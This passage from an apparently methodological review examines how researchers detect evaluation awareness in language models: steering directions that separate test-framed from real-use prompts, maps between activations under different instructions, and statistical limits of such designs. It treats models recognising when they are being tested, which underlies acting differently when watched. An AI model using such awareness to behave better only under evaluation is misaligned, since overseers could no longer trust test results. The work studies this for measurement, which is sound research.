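Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, have more confidence in matched prompts. They took 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues, each presenting the same task in two ways, for example as a message from a real user and as a message from an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the two last-token vectors in each pair and used the resulting direction to separate questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in WildChat. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters).

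Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark questions and conversations differed in topic, style and length. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect those differences because the 16 pairs matched on all three. This is a good argument about how the direction was computed, since whatever the two versions of a task share cancels in the subtraction, and the pairs included no prompts from MASK or WildChat. They also report that a comparison with random directions supports their interpretation.

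The AUROC could still reflect prompt length, because the test prompts differ in length and a direction built without any length difference can still overlap with the direction along which long and short prompts differ. At several layers, particularly in the OLMo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the direction tended to score real conversations as more evaluation-like than benchmark questions. Accidental overlap would explain this more easily than a consistent representation of evaluation would. The comparison with random directions is fair only if each random direction is also scored at its best layer.

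Matching also doesn't determine which framings to compare. If all 16 pairs contrasted the same two phrases, adding more pairs would only estimate that contrast more precisely. Noël recommends varying the phrases from pair to pair so that the average covers several framings.

Heidari and colleagues also pushed activations towards the evaluation side of the direction during generation, and three of the four models more often mentioned being tested. The largest increases were between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that the direction is connected with evaluation, provided that other vectors of the same length have less effect. That condition may not hold, since *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) cites work in which unrelated vectors suppressed mentions of testing as effectively as vectors designed to do so.

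A more direct test would apply the direction to identical tasks in framings that were not used to build it. Directions from different framings could pass this test despite their low cosines. In Noël's data, the difference for a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the average difference, so it departed from the average by only about 12% of its length. A direction with a cosine of 0.27 to that average would therefore order the two versions of nearly every task correctly.

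### A series of maps between two instructions

Keeping the task text fixed also lets a researcher see how each task's activation vector moves between framings. Two-sample tests compare only the overall distributions. If a round cloud of vectors rotated about its centre, its mean and covariance would stay the same even though nearly every vector had moved.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, used this pairing to test whether a mean shift accounts for the whole change. They showed models the same texts or images with two different instructions. For example, three language models read 1,920 short stories with the question "What topic is this text about?" and again with "What emotion does this text express?". Three vision-language models received images with questions such as whether there were people and how many. For each layer, Cheng and Kriegeskorte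 fitted five increasingly flexible maps from the last-token vectors under one instruction to those under the other.

| Map | Formula for a row vector $x$ | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x+b$ | Every vector moves by the same amount |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $b+c(x-a)Q$ | The whole cloud turns, reflects, grows or shrinks |
| Axis scaling | $b+(x-a)QD$ | Each axis also stretches by its own factor |
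| Affine | $b+(x-a)M$ | Coordinates mix in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | $b+g(x-a)$ | A small neural network bends the space |

Here $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $D$ is diagonal and $M$ is any matrix. They fitted each map to four-fifths of the stimuli and measured on the rest how much of the change it explained:

$$R_k^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\|x_i^B-f_k(x_i^A)\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i^B-x_i^A\|^2}.$$

A map's contribution is its $R_k^2$ minus that of the map before it. For translation, $R^2$ is the squared length of the average difference divided by the average squared length of the individual differences. If every stimulus moves by the same vector, $R^2$ equals 1 and the mean shift accounts for the whole change. Noël's notices come close to this case, since a cosine of 0.9925 between one task's difference and the average implies an $R^2$ of about 0.985.

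Changing the question had more complicated effects, though translation still explained the largest share of the change and dominated the early layers. The affine step added the second-largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis scaling and the nonlinear step added the least. This order was the same for all six kinds of instruction pair. The later steps contributed mostly in the middle and final layers, where the total change was also much larger. Translation explained less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B, the oldest of the language models, than in those of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

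Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map describes the change well. Their nonlinear network contributed little, but this is weak evidence that the change is entirely affine, because the network had one hidden layer of 512 units. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a network like this can't reproduce every affine map, let alone every nonlinear one. They describe the network's contribution as a lower bound.

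They also reworded instruction B in three ways and checked whether maps fitted to the rewordings predicted the activations for the original. In Llama 3 8B, these maps did nearly as well as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, this held mainly in deeper layers. These results are compatible with Noël's low cosines, because rewording a question doesn't change what is being asked, whereas Noël's notices describe different kinds of test and different kinds of use.

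### Replacing the hidden state

A map can explain most of the variance and still miss the part that affects the output. To test for this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model with instruction A, replaced the last token's vector at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted the real vector from instruction B at the same place.

Translation leaves every distance between stimuli unchanged, and rotation with uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor, so neither can make stories with the same emotion cluster together. The affine map was the first to nearly reproduce the arrangement of stimuli under instruction B. But even translation changed the answers considerably, and each further map brought them closer to the answers given under instruction B.

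Cheng and Kriegeskorte give seven example images for LLaVA-OneVision. Instruction A asked whether there were people in the image, and instruction B asked how many. Translation at layer 22 gave the same answer as the real vector for four images, rotation with uniform scaling for six, and the affine map for all seven. When instruction A was "What is 2+2?", translation made the model answer "two" for six of the seven images, including one with five people, so it had apparently changed the kind of answer without making it depend on the image. Rotation with uniform scaling gave "five" for that image and zero for two images without people.

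These replacements show that a mapped vector can be enough to change the answer, but not that the model itself uses such a map to get from one state to the other. Other experiments give reason not to assume that intervening on activations is equivalent to changing the prompt. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), prompts naming Kantian or utilitarian ethics raised the score for one framework and lowered it for the other, but vectors built for the two frameworks changed both scores in nearly the same way. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found a direction from which a cue in the prompt could be read, and replaced the activation along it with its value under a different cue. This had less than 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue itself.

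### The framing words and the number of framings

Even when the task text is fixed, the words framing it differ. It helps to read the activations at a token in the shared text, because that token has the same embedding in both versions. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) explains that any separation in later layers must then come from the surrounding words. But it could come from any property of those words, including their length, tone or vocabulary.

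One control is to replace the framing with text of the same length but unrelated meaning. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used two such templates to study directions that separate true statements from false ones. An instruction to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction. The control templates also changed it, but less, so part of the change came from having any extra text. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy placed the same texts in templates for several tasks and in strings of random words. Probes did not consistently perform better with the template for their own task, and random words sometimes improved their performance.

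A change in a vector's direction does not always change its effect on behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built steering vectors from the same data using seven types of prompt. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type of prompt was consistently better at changing the model's answers.

The framing is the unit of inference for a claim about evaluation framings in general. With one evaluation notice and one deployment notice, swapping the labels leaves the distance between the averages unchanged, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 1 however many tasks the researcher uses. With six of each, there are 462 distinct groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. Noël's 36 pairings come from only 12 notices, so they are not 36 independent observations. Treating them as independent raised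 the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

Estimating the common direction with a cosine of 0.9 would take about 11 notices of each kind, based on the variance shares above. That figure applies if the notices are a random sample from some population. One researcher wrote all of Noël's notices, and notices by other people might vary more.
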